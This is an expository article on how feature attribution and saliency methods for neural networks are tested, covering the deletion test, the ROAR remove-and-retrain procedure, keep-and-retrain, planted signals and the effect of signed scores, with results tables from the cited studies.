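# Testing feature attribution methods by retraining and by planted signals

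## What feature attribution methods claim, and why the claim is hard to check

Feature attribution methods are meant to explain individual decisions of a machine learning model. Given a trained model and one input, a method gives each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it mattered to the model's output. The scores for one input make up an attribution map, which for images is usually called a saliency map and drawn as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers built most of these methods for neural networks, whose decisions depend on millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret directly.

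Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gave an image classifier a photograph of a dog and a cat and computed one map for each of two classes. The high scores were on the cat in the map for "tiger cat" and on the dog in the map for "boxer".

For text, feature attribution methods score words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but for one post the top-scored words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to Christianity or atheism. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, which explains its high score. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the data at hand but has no meaningful connection to the task, is called a spurious signal, or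 shortcut.

One of the main reasons to compute attribution maps is to catch models that rely on shortcuts. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer detector trained on X-rays from two hospitals, one of them a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its images. The stamp predicts cancer, so the detector may learn to use it. If the attribution map shows this, someone can fix the data, but if the map misses it, the hospital deploys a flawed model with more confidence than it had before checking the map.

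### The methods

The simplest score is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a linear model. If the score for a class is $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ shows how much pixel $i$ counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score:

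$$e_i = \left| \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes how the gradient travels back through the network. Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary backward pass stops at units whose input was negative. The guided version also stops wherever the backward signal is negative. The resulting pictures are much sharper, but as the method's inventors noted, they no longer show the true gradient of any function.

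Integrated gradients deals with a different weakness, saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy is to pick a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

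$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to exactly $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

Gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the derivative for a pixel can swing sharply between two images that no person could tell apart, and proposed averaging the swings away. SmoothGrad adds random noise $\eta_j$ to the image $n$ times, computes a map $M$ for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

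$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \eta_j)$$

SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging. It never had its own paper. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that it was the default setting in SmoothGrad's public code. VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean. Since a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are closely related, and both discard the sign of the scores. SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad can each be applied to any gradient-based method.

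Grad-CAM works near the end of an image network instead of at the pixels. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$ (14 by 14 in some common networks), each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM gives every grid a weight $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score over that grid, and adds them up:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The map is blurry by construction.

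LIME and SHAP need no gradients and so work on any model. LIME, the method behind the newsgroup example, deletes random subsets of words (or greys out random patches of an image), records the model's output on each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, with copies nearer the original counting for more. The weights of the linear model are the scores. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The score of feature $i$ is the change in output when $i$ joins a set $S$ of features already present, averaged over every order in which the features could arrive:

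$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!} \big[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the values of the features in $S$. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations, such as a LIME-style regression with specially chosen weights.

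These formulas measure different things, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, because the smaller value sets the result, while a Shapley-style method assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between those answers somewhat subjective, so there may be no single correct number for a feature. However, as Zhou and colleagues state, a map that highlights features the model completely ignores is a bad explanation under any definition.

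### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map can be good in two largely unrelated ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces people. The worst case it describes is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the explanation sensible, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

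Someone judging a map by eye can compare it only with their own idea of what matters. If the scores are concentrated on a bird, the viewer approves, because people recognise a bird by looking at the bird itself. But the classifier may have learned to rely on the branches behind it, in which case the viewer would approve a false map and reject a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation.

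Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for testing SmoothGrad, so they followed earlier work and judged maps by visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object rather than the background. SmoothGrad beat both the plain gradient and integrated gradients by that standard on a random sample of 200 images. Smilkov and colleagues also acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might be exactly the ones the network uses. If they are, smoothing makes the map more visually coherent but less accurate.

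In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that visual inspection can be a very poor way to judge saliency maps. An edge detector, a fixed filter with no access to any model, produced images strikingly similar to the output of some saliency methods. The researchers then replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the maps. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not, no matter how many layers they randomized. Integrated gradients fell somewhere between. The signs of its scores scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the picture stayed visible after several layers had been randomized. This is partly because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference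 is the image itself, so the image's edges show up in the map.

Measuring whether explanations make people better at their jobs does not check this claim. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every score the system showed them would be meaningless.

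Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, because one number per feature cannot represent everything a network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring faithfulness by degree, so that a method can count as faithful enough for a given model and task.

### Marking without an answer key

Measuring even a degree of faithfulness requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which features the model uses. But the attribution method was supposed to supply that knowledge. Hooker and colleagues observe that anyone who already had it would have no reason to estimate feature importance. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this the paradox of explanation evaluation in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*.

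A strange map always has two possible causes, a flaw in the network or an error in the method. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, and found that the word "charles" scored as a trigger for yes/no questions. They interpreted this as a flaw in the network, but the map alone isn't enough to rule out an error in the method. There is slightly more evidence in the newsgroup case, because the word counts show that the classifier could have used "Posting" as a cue, though not that it did.

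Human annotations have the same problem. One common check measures how much of an attribution map falls inside a box that someone drew around the object, but the surroundings can also be real evidence for a classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly whose attribution map also highlights the leaf under it. They could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a flaw in the attribution method from a flaw in the model, so they derived their method from axioms instead. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies whose results can vary with the task and the model.

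### The deletion test

The best-known proxy comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. The idea is that if the top-scored parts of an image really carry the decision, destroying them should hurt the model quickly. Samek and colleagues divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the squares by their attribution scores. They overwrite the top-ranked square with random values, run the damaged image through the same model, and record how far the score for the predicted class has fallen. Then they overwrite the next square, and so on for 100 squares, which comes to 15.7% of the image. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ deletions and $L$ for their total number, the mark for the method is the average drop:

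$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over images, with 5,040 from each of three datasets. A larger value means a steeper fall and, supposedly, a better map. The team also deleted squares in random order as a control, since any useful method should beat a ranking that ignores the model. Input gradients failed to beat the control on one of the three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which members of the team had helped invent, scored highest on all three.

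In the text version of this test, researchers erase the top-ranked words and expect the model's decision to change, or erase the bottom-ranked words and expect it to stay the same.

Deletion tests take little compute because they need no training, and they are still widely used. They can mislead even when the model's logic is simple. Zhou and colleagues consider a model that outputs "yes" if either of two features is present. When an input has both, deleting one doesn't change the output, so whichever feature is deleted first appears useless.

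The more serious objection to the test is that a damaged image, such as a photograph with a hundred squares of coloured static in it, resembles nothing the network saw in training. This difference between training data and test data is called distribution shift, and under it a network's output can drop simply because the input is odd. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. Wang and Wang, whose work Cai and colleagues describe, later showed that one can search directly for deletion orders that maximise the drop, and that these orders do not reflect how the model behaves.

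Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of clean images correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so much of the information had survived. This suggests that only about 13 points of the 76-point drop came from lost information, and the rest came from testing the first network on a kind of image it had not been trained on. The split is rough, because the new network may have learned to use pixels that the old one ignored, and deleting 90% of an image is much harsher than the 15.7% in the original test. A deletion test alone cannot separate the two parts of the drop. The random control corrects for the shift only if deleting random squares disrupts the model as much as deleting the chosen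 ones, which is not guaranteed.

There are two ways around this problem. The first, which Hooker and colleagues named remove-and-retrain (ROAR), is to delete the top-scored features from both the training and test data, train a new model on what is left, and see how well it does. This greatly reduces the mismatch between training and test data, but it requires training many networks, none of which is the model whose decisions the method explained. The second is to plant a signal that predicts the label, so that the answer is known beforehand, and check whether the attribution maps highlight it. This keeps the explained model in place, but the experimenter has to make sure that the model really uses the planted signal, since a detector that could read the timestamp on an X-ray may still rely on the tissue.

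## Deleting top-ranked features and retraining: the procedure and its first results

Hooker and colleagues described ROAR in a 2018 workshop paper, *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, and presented the full version at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. They reasoned that if a ranking correctly puts the most important pixels at the top, deleting those pixels should lower a network's accuracy even after it is retrained on the altered images.

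### The procedure

For one attribution method, the test runs as follows.

1. Train a network on the original images. This is the explained model.
2. Compute an attribution map for every image in both the training set and the test set, for the class that the explained model predicts.
3. Rank the pixels of each image by score, and replace the top fraction $t$ with one fixed colour, the mean of each colour channel.
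4. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights. This is the retrained model.
5. Measure the retrained model's accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for other values of $t$. Hooker and colleagues used 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

If $M_t(x)$ is the mask for image $x$, meaning the set of top-scored positions, and $c$ is the fixed colour, then step 3 turns each pixel $x_i$ into

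$$x'_i = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } i \in M_t(x) \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Low accuracy in step 5 counts in the method's favour. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give pseudo-code for the procedure in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* and note that keeping the original weights instead of training new ones turns it into the older deletion test.

Step 4 is meant to address the distribution shift. The retrained model has seen the fixed colour, a flat grey, in images of every class, so it can learn that grey doesn't help predict the class. This requires the colour $c$ to occur in the training data and be independent of the label.

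The accuracy after retraining isn't enough to judge a method, because nobody knows in advance how far accuracy would fall with a perfect ranking. Hooker and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure with two control rankings that don't depend on the model being explained. One puts the pixels in random order, as in the deletion test. The other comes from a Sobel filter, an edge detector that gives high scores where brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels.

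### Sixteen features with a known answer

Before turning to photographs, Hooker and colleagues tried the test on artificial data for which they knew the right ranking. Each example is a list of 16 numbers:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ and $\eta$ are random numbers and $\epsilon$ is a list of 16 random numbers, all drawn afresh for each example. The lists $a$ and $d$ are the same for every example. The label depends only on $z$. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on $z$, and the other twelve contain only noise. The model is linear and fitted by least squares.

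The team compared the correct ranking, a random ranking and the correct ranking reversed. The reversed ranking is the worst possible one, since it deletes all twelve noise features before any informative one. Without retraining, however, accuracy fell quickly under this ranking, as if the deleted features were important. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones remained. The correct ranking removes all the information about the label within the first 25% of deletions.

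The misleading result without retraining comes from the term $d\,\eta$. All 16 features share this noise, and it is about ten times as strong as the signal. A smaller version with three features shows what happens:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \frac{z}{10} + 2\eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

The feature $x_3$ contains no information about $z$, but a model can use it to remove the noise from $x_1$ by computing $x_1 - x_3 = z/10$, which gets every label right. If $x_3$ is replaced with its average, zero, the same model outputs $z/10 + \eta$. The noise is much larger than the signal, so accuracy falls to about 53%, barely above chance. In a deletion test without retraining, $x_3$ would therefore appear crucial. But a new model trained on only $x_1$ and $x_2$ can compute $2x_1 - x_2 = z/10$ and get every label right again. The same thing happens with 16 features. After the twelve noise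 features are removed, a new model can still separate $z$ from $\eta$ because the four informative features contain different mixtures of the two.

The example is a good argument for retraining, but it also reveals a problem. The model that computes $x_1 - x_3$ relies on $x_3$, so a faithful attribution map for that model should give $x_3$ a high score. Attribution methods are supposed to identify the features a particular model uses, and the upside-down ranking isn't obviously the worst answer by that standard, even though it is the worst possible ranking of how much information the features carry about the label.

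### The main experiment

Hooker and colleagues then ran ROAR on three collections of photographs. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images of all kinds of objects. Birdsnap has about 47,000 training images of birds, sorted by species, and Food-101 has about 76,000 training images of prepared dishes. For all three, they used a ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 50 layers. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 76.68% for ImageNet, 66.65% for Birdsnap and 84.54% for Food-101.

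The team started from three base methods, which were the plain gradient, integrated gradients (with a black baseline and 25 steps along the path) and guided backpropagation. They wrapped each one in SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, using 15 noisy copies of each image. They also tested versions that square the scores without noise or averaging. By their count, they had 18 estimators. For each estimator, they altered all three image collections at five levels, once by deleting the top-ranked pixels and once by keeping only those pixels. That gives 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total.

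Producing the maps also took a lot of computation. SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients takes 375 gradient computations per image (15 times 25), or roughly half a billion for ImageNet.

Deleting pixels at random did surprisingly little damage. ImageNet accuracy was still 69.13% with half of the pixels deleted and 63.53% with 90% deleted. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so one pixel in ten, scattered evenly, still gives a rough version of the whole picture. On Birdsnap, deleting 90% at random did more damage and left accuracy at 38.12%, perhaps because telling similar species apart depends on finer detail. Scattering grey dots over a picture is an inefficient way to hide its content, so one would expect any informed ranking to lower accuracy more.

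Most of the methods did not. The table gives the average accuracy of the retrained networks on ImageNet, in percent. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

| Ranking | 10% deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
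| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient) | 72.08 | 71.77 | 70.10 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

In Hooker and colleagues' results, all three base methods did worse than random deletion on every dataset when at least 30% of pixels were deleted, and the gap grew with the amount deleted. They report that this was true at every level, but with only 10% of pixels deleted, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets. The gap was largest on Birdsnap, where deleting the top 90% of pixels according to integrated gradients left an accuracy of 60.30%, while random deletion lowered it to 38.12%.

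That gap is too large to be due to chance. Deleting a random 90% of pixels is the same operation as keeping a random 10%, and the team ran both. The averages were 63.53% and 63.60% on ImageNet, and 38.12% and 37.24% on Birdsnap, so repeating the experiment changed the average by less than one percentage point.

The three base methods also had similar scores, although their formulas have little in common. At 90% deletion, the best and worst differed by 3.6 points on ImageNet, 4.2 on Birdsnap and 5.2 on Food-101.

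When guided backpropagation ranked the pixels in Birdsnap images, the retrained network's accuracy was 55.47% with half of the pixels deleted but 59.76% with 90% deleted. Deleting more of the original pixels only removes information, so the network probably picked up clues from the positions of the grey pixels, which can trace the shape of a bird.

### Smoothing and squaring

SmoothGrad's maps look coherent, but they did not generally do better under ROAR. With 90% of ImageNet's pixels deleted, accuracy was 70.10% for the smoothed gradient and 66.75% for the plain gradient, so smoothing took 15 times as much computation and produced a worse ranking. Smoothing did help guided backpropagation, but at 90% deletion the combination still did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets. These results fit the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, since the maps that looked better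 to people were often no better at locating the information.

Squaring the base methods' scores, with no smoothing, moved the methods from worse than random to slightly better. Squaring turns negative scores positive, so the ranking depends only on the size of a score, and a pixel with a strongly negative score moves from the bottom of the ranking to near the top. Hooker and colleagues inferred that a negative score may indicate importance as much as a positive one does.

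SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than the other methods. On ImageNet, deleting the pixels they ranked highest when applied to the gradient reduced accuracy to about 11% and 10%, respectively, while deleting the same number of pixels at random left it above 63%. On Birdsnap, deleting the top 10% of pixels ranked by SmoothGrad-Squared with guided backpropagation reduced accuracy to 38.80%, about the same as deleting 90% at random. Both methods worked best with the gradient on ImageNet and Food-101, and with guided backpropagation on Birdsnap.

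It is less clear why these two methods did so much better. Squaring alone brought a small gain, and averaging alone brought none for the gradient or integrated gradients, so the benefit must come from combining the two. Hooker and colleagues left the question of why the combination helps to future research. The formulas for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad differ only by the squared mean that VarGrad subtracts. If the noisy maps average out to nearly zero, that term is tiny, which would explain why the two methods scored nearly the same.

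The two successful methods tend to blank out whole objects, while the base methods leave scattered grey dots. The successful methods may have found the pixels the network uses, or it may be that blanking out solid shapes hurts accuracy more wherever they fall. Song and colleagues later found that deleting one randomly placed rectangle hurts accuracy far more than deleting the same number of scattered pixels.

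### What a drop in accuracy means

If accuracy drops after retraining, Hooker and colleagues conclude that the deleted pixels contained information about the class that the remaining pixels could not replace. If accuracy does not drop, the deleted pixels may have been uninformative, or they may have been redundant, so that the retrained network could find the same information elsewhere in the image. If the information is redundant, accuracy may not drop until every copy has been deleted, which is one reason to test deleting several different fractions of the pixels, up to 90%.

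Both readings are about the data. Using them to judge an attribution map requires assuming that the explained model used the same information that a retrained model would miss. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Hooker and colleagues raised this point, writing that people compute attribution maps to find out how their existing model makes its decisions, whereas ROAR trains many new models and tests those.

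The reviewer's example was a set of handwritten digits with a decoy in the corner of each image that reveals the label. If a classifier uses only the corner, a faithful attribution map highlights the corner and ignores the digit. When ROAR deletes the corner, the retrained model learns to classify the images by their digits instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores poorly. A map that highlighted both the corner and the digit would score better, even though the original classifier ignored the digit. This is a serious objection because the decoy is the kind of shortcut that an attribution map ought to reveal.

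The results are still informative. A good ImageNet classifier gets three out of four images right, so it must be finding class information somewhere, and a ranking of the pixels it relies on should largely reflect where that information is. It would be strange if such a ranking did worse than a random one. But the experiment established only that rankings did worse than random under ROAR, which is a weaker finding than that they are unrelated to what the model does.

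Another reviewer complained that the test hardly distinguished between methods, apart from the two that did very well, and suspected it might favour coarse maps over fine-grained ones. The team had not included any coarse method such as Grad-CAM, so there was no way to tell. A third reviewer was more favourable and saw no need for one test to separate every method from every other, but observed that the paper used ROAR to evaluate attribution methods without really evaluating ROAR.

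Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, ran the missing comparison while testing their own method, InputIBA. To reduce the computation needed for retraining, they used CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were deleted. It dropped much earlier with Grad-CAM, InputIBA and two other methods that search for the parts of an image a prediction depends on.

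Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation also did poorly outside the original datasets, while at least one popular method, Grad-CAM, did well. Grad-CAM did slightly better than InputIBA, whose maps are much sharper, which gives some support to the reviewer's suspicion about coarse maps. Zhang and colleagues guessed that smoothness was the reason, blurred their own InputIBA maps, and found that the difference disappeared. Blurring a finished map adds no information about the model, so a ROAR score must depend at least partly on something other than how much the map shows about the model.

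Researchers continue to use the test to promote new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces a variant of integrated gradients and reports that deleting half of the pixels reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, lower than for any other method compared. The paper treats this as proof that the variant finds the features essential to the model's decisions, the same inference from data to model that the NeurIPS reviewer questioned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still rates retraining among the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift. The survey also notes that the computation required has limited such tests to small experiments, which makes the original study's 2,700 networks unusual.

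### Keeping the top-ranked pixels instead

The other half of the 540 datasets came from the reverse experiment, keep-and-retrain. It keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces everything else with the mean colour, so a good ranking should leave accuracy high. Hooker and colleagues put these results in an appendix because the experiment separated the methods poorly. With half of the pixels kept, ImageNet accuracy for all the rankings was between 69.18% and 72.66%, a range of less than four points, compared with 33 points when ROAR deleted half.

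One reason is that a model retrained on a random 10% of the pixels already reaches 63.60% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.68% on intact images, so even a perfect ranking could beat random by only about 13 points. Deletion allows a much wider range, since accuracy can fall from 63% almost to zero. Hooker and colleagues concluded that ROAR was the more discriminating test and based their findings on it.

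The appendix results for ImageNet reverse the order of the methods when only 10% of the pixels are kept. Guided backpropagation, which did worst when 90% of the pixels were deleted, did best here, at 71.03% accuracy. VarGrad on the gradient, the most destructive ranking under ROAR, came last at 53.38%, ten points below random. If both tests measured how well a method identifies important pixels, we would not expect the best method in one to come last in the other.

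The disagreement is even clearer on Birdsnap, where random deletion does more harm and leaves more room for improvement. With 10% of the pixels kept, every attribution method beat random selection by at least ten points. Integrated gradients, which had looked much worse than random under ROAR, reached 62.64% accuracy, four points below the accuracy on intact images. Keeping a random 10% of the pixels gave 37.24%.

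Deleting the top 90% of pixels leaves the lowest-scored 10%, so the two experiments together show how useful the pixels at each end of a ranking are. For integrated gradients on Birdsnap, accuracy is 62.64% with only the highest-scored tenth of the pixels, 60.30% with only the lowest-scored tenth, and about 38% with a random tenth, so the ranking is clearly not random. The method puts useful pixels at the top and nearly equally useful ones at the very bottom, which ROAR never deletes. Cai and colleagues trace such results to negative scores and redundant features.

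## Why a correct ranking can score worse than random: signed scores and redundant features

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation mostly did worse than random under ROAR. On ImageNet, so did the Sobel edge filter, which has no access to the network. A result below random therefore does not by itself show whether a ranking contains information about the network. Even a faithful ranking can do worse than random, and one reason is the signs of the attribution scores.

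### Negative scores

A feature's score is positive if the feature raises the network's output for the predicted class, and negative if it lowers that output. Features that make no difference score close to zero, in the middle of the ranking. ROAR deletes from the highest score down, so it never reaches the features with large negative scores, even though they strongly affect the network's output. Cai and colleagues call this the sign issue in their analysis, published at the AAAI conference in March 2026.

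A negative score usually marks evidence for some other class, but that evidence still helps identify the object. One example is a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Deleting the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest left strokes that resembled a 1. The same procedure turned a 9 into something like a 4. A retrained network can learn to classify these fragments as 7 and 9.

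Cai and colleagues also prove that deletion can make such features more informative. Suppose a network correctly classifies 100 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, and treats grass as evidence for "dog". Grass appears in 80 of the dog photographs and 60 of the cat photographs. ROAR deletes the grass from the dog photographs, where its attribution score is high, but leaves it in the cat photographs, where its score is below zero.

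| | Cats with grass | Dogs with grass | Best accuracy from grass alone | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 60 | 80 | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| After deletion | 60 | 0 | 80% | 0.40 bits |

Mutual information measures how much information the grass gives about the label, and one bit would be enough to determine the label. Before the deletion, grass was a weak sign of a dog. The deletion itself adds information about the label to the images, making grass a certain sign of a cat, which is the reverse of the real pattern.

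The proof uses an approximation and assumes that the shared feature is more common than the class it weakly supports. It therefore shows that the effect can occur, but not how large it is in real photographs.

Pixels on the object itself can also have negative scores. Classifiers usually convert the raw class scores $o_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$f_y = \frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

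Suppose there are only two classes, and striped fur raises the raw score for "tabby" by 1 and for "tiger cat" by 2. The probability of "tabby" then falls, so a map of that probability gives the fur a negative score even though the fur raises the raw score for "tabby". A map can therefore be correct even if it gives parts of the object negative scores.

### Ranking by size, and keeping instead of deleting

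The simplest remedy Cai and colleagues consider is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores, so that features with strong evidence against the class are removed along with those with strong evidence for it.

They prefer keep-and-retrain, the reverse experiment that Hooker's team had put in an appendix. ROAR requires a method to find everything in the image that could reveal the class. In keep-and-retrain, the top-ranked features only need to be enough to recognise the class, so a method can leave out negative evidence or spare copies of the same information without hurting its score. The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks, in percent, on three small image collections. Lower is better for the method in the "deleted" rows, and higher is better in the "kept" rows.

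| | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top 90% deleted | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| MNIST, top 10% kept | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10, top 90% deleted | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10, top 10% kept | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL-10, top 90% deleted | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL-10, top 10% kept | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

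In the "deleted" rows, every method did worse than random, which reproduces the original finding. In the "kept" rows, every method did better than random, and integrated gradients came first on all three collections. On MNIST, the tenth of the pixels that integrated gradients scored highest and the tenth it scored lowest were almost equally useful. Integrated gradients showed the same pattern on Birdsnap in 2019. We would expect this pattern from signed scores, because the lowest-scored tenth contains the strongest negative evidence.

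Hooker and colleagues dismissed keep-and-retrain because it separated the methods less well than ROAR did. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR's wider spread came from comparing signed scores with unsigned ones. The 2019 figures support this explanation. With half of the ImageNet pixels deleted, only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which discard signs, had very low accuracies.

Their last remedy is to freeze the explained model's hidden layers and train only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. This keeps the test closer to the model whose decisions the method explained. It is also about 100 times faster than full retraining, because it uses a tenth of the images and a tenth of the passes through them. But frozen layers cannot adapt to damaged images, so some of the distribution shift returns. With a random 90% of ImageNet pixels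 deleted, a ResNet-50 with a retrained head reached 12.98% accuracy, while Hooker's fully retrained networks reached over 63%.

Cai and colleagues used this faster test on ImageNet to compare a ResNet-50 with a Swin transformer, an image classifier based on attention. The table gives accuracy in percent with half the pixels removed. In the "kept" columns the ranking uses signed scores, and in the "deleted" columns it uses their absolute values.

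| Ranking | ResNet-50, top half kept | ResNet-50, top half deleted | Swin, top half kept | Swin, top half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.11 | 38.11 | 45.39 | 45.39 |
| Gradient | 32.43 | 27.70 | 43.26 | 49.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 50.13 | 20.94 | 52.03 | 47.98 |

On the ResNet-50, integrated gradients did much better than random in both directions. The plain gradient did better than random when ranked by size but worse when ranked by sign. This makes sense because the gradient is positive only where brightening a pixel would raise the class score, so a pixel that supports the class by being dark can have a negative gradient.

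On the Swin transformer, integrated gradients performed about as well as random ranking, and deleting the half of the pixels it ranked highest did slightly less damage than deleting pixels at random. Cai and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The network's output may be flat along most of the path from the baseline to the image, making nearly all the summed gradients uninformative. Or the effects of interacting features may cancel out. Their example is $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at the point $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Along the straight path between them, $x_1 = x_2$ and both gradients are zero, so both features score zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points on the path avoids this. When only the top 10% of pixels were kept, the Swin transformer reached 42.92% accuracy with the noisy version's ranking, compared with 9.92%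 with the ordinary version's and 8.01% with a random one.

Cai and colleagues cite the success of integrated gradients as evidence that their tests work, since there are theoretical reasons to prefer the method. That reasoning is partly circular, because the tests are meant to check whether the method preferred in theory is the most faithful. Integrated gradients failed on the Swin transformer, which is some reassurance that the tests don't give it a good score every time.

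### What signs leave unexplained

The 2019 experiments by Hooker and colleagues directly tested the sign explanation, since squaring the scores removes their signs. Squaring helped guided backpropagation most, improving it by 8.43 percentage points with 90% of the pixels deleted, but all three base methods ended up only slightly better than random. This suggests that signs were not the whole problem, because removing them should otherwise have revealed good rankings.

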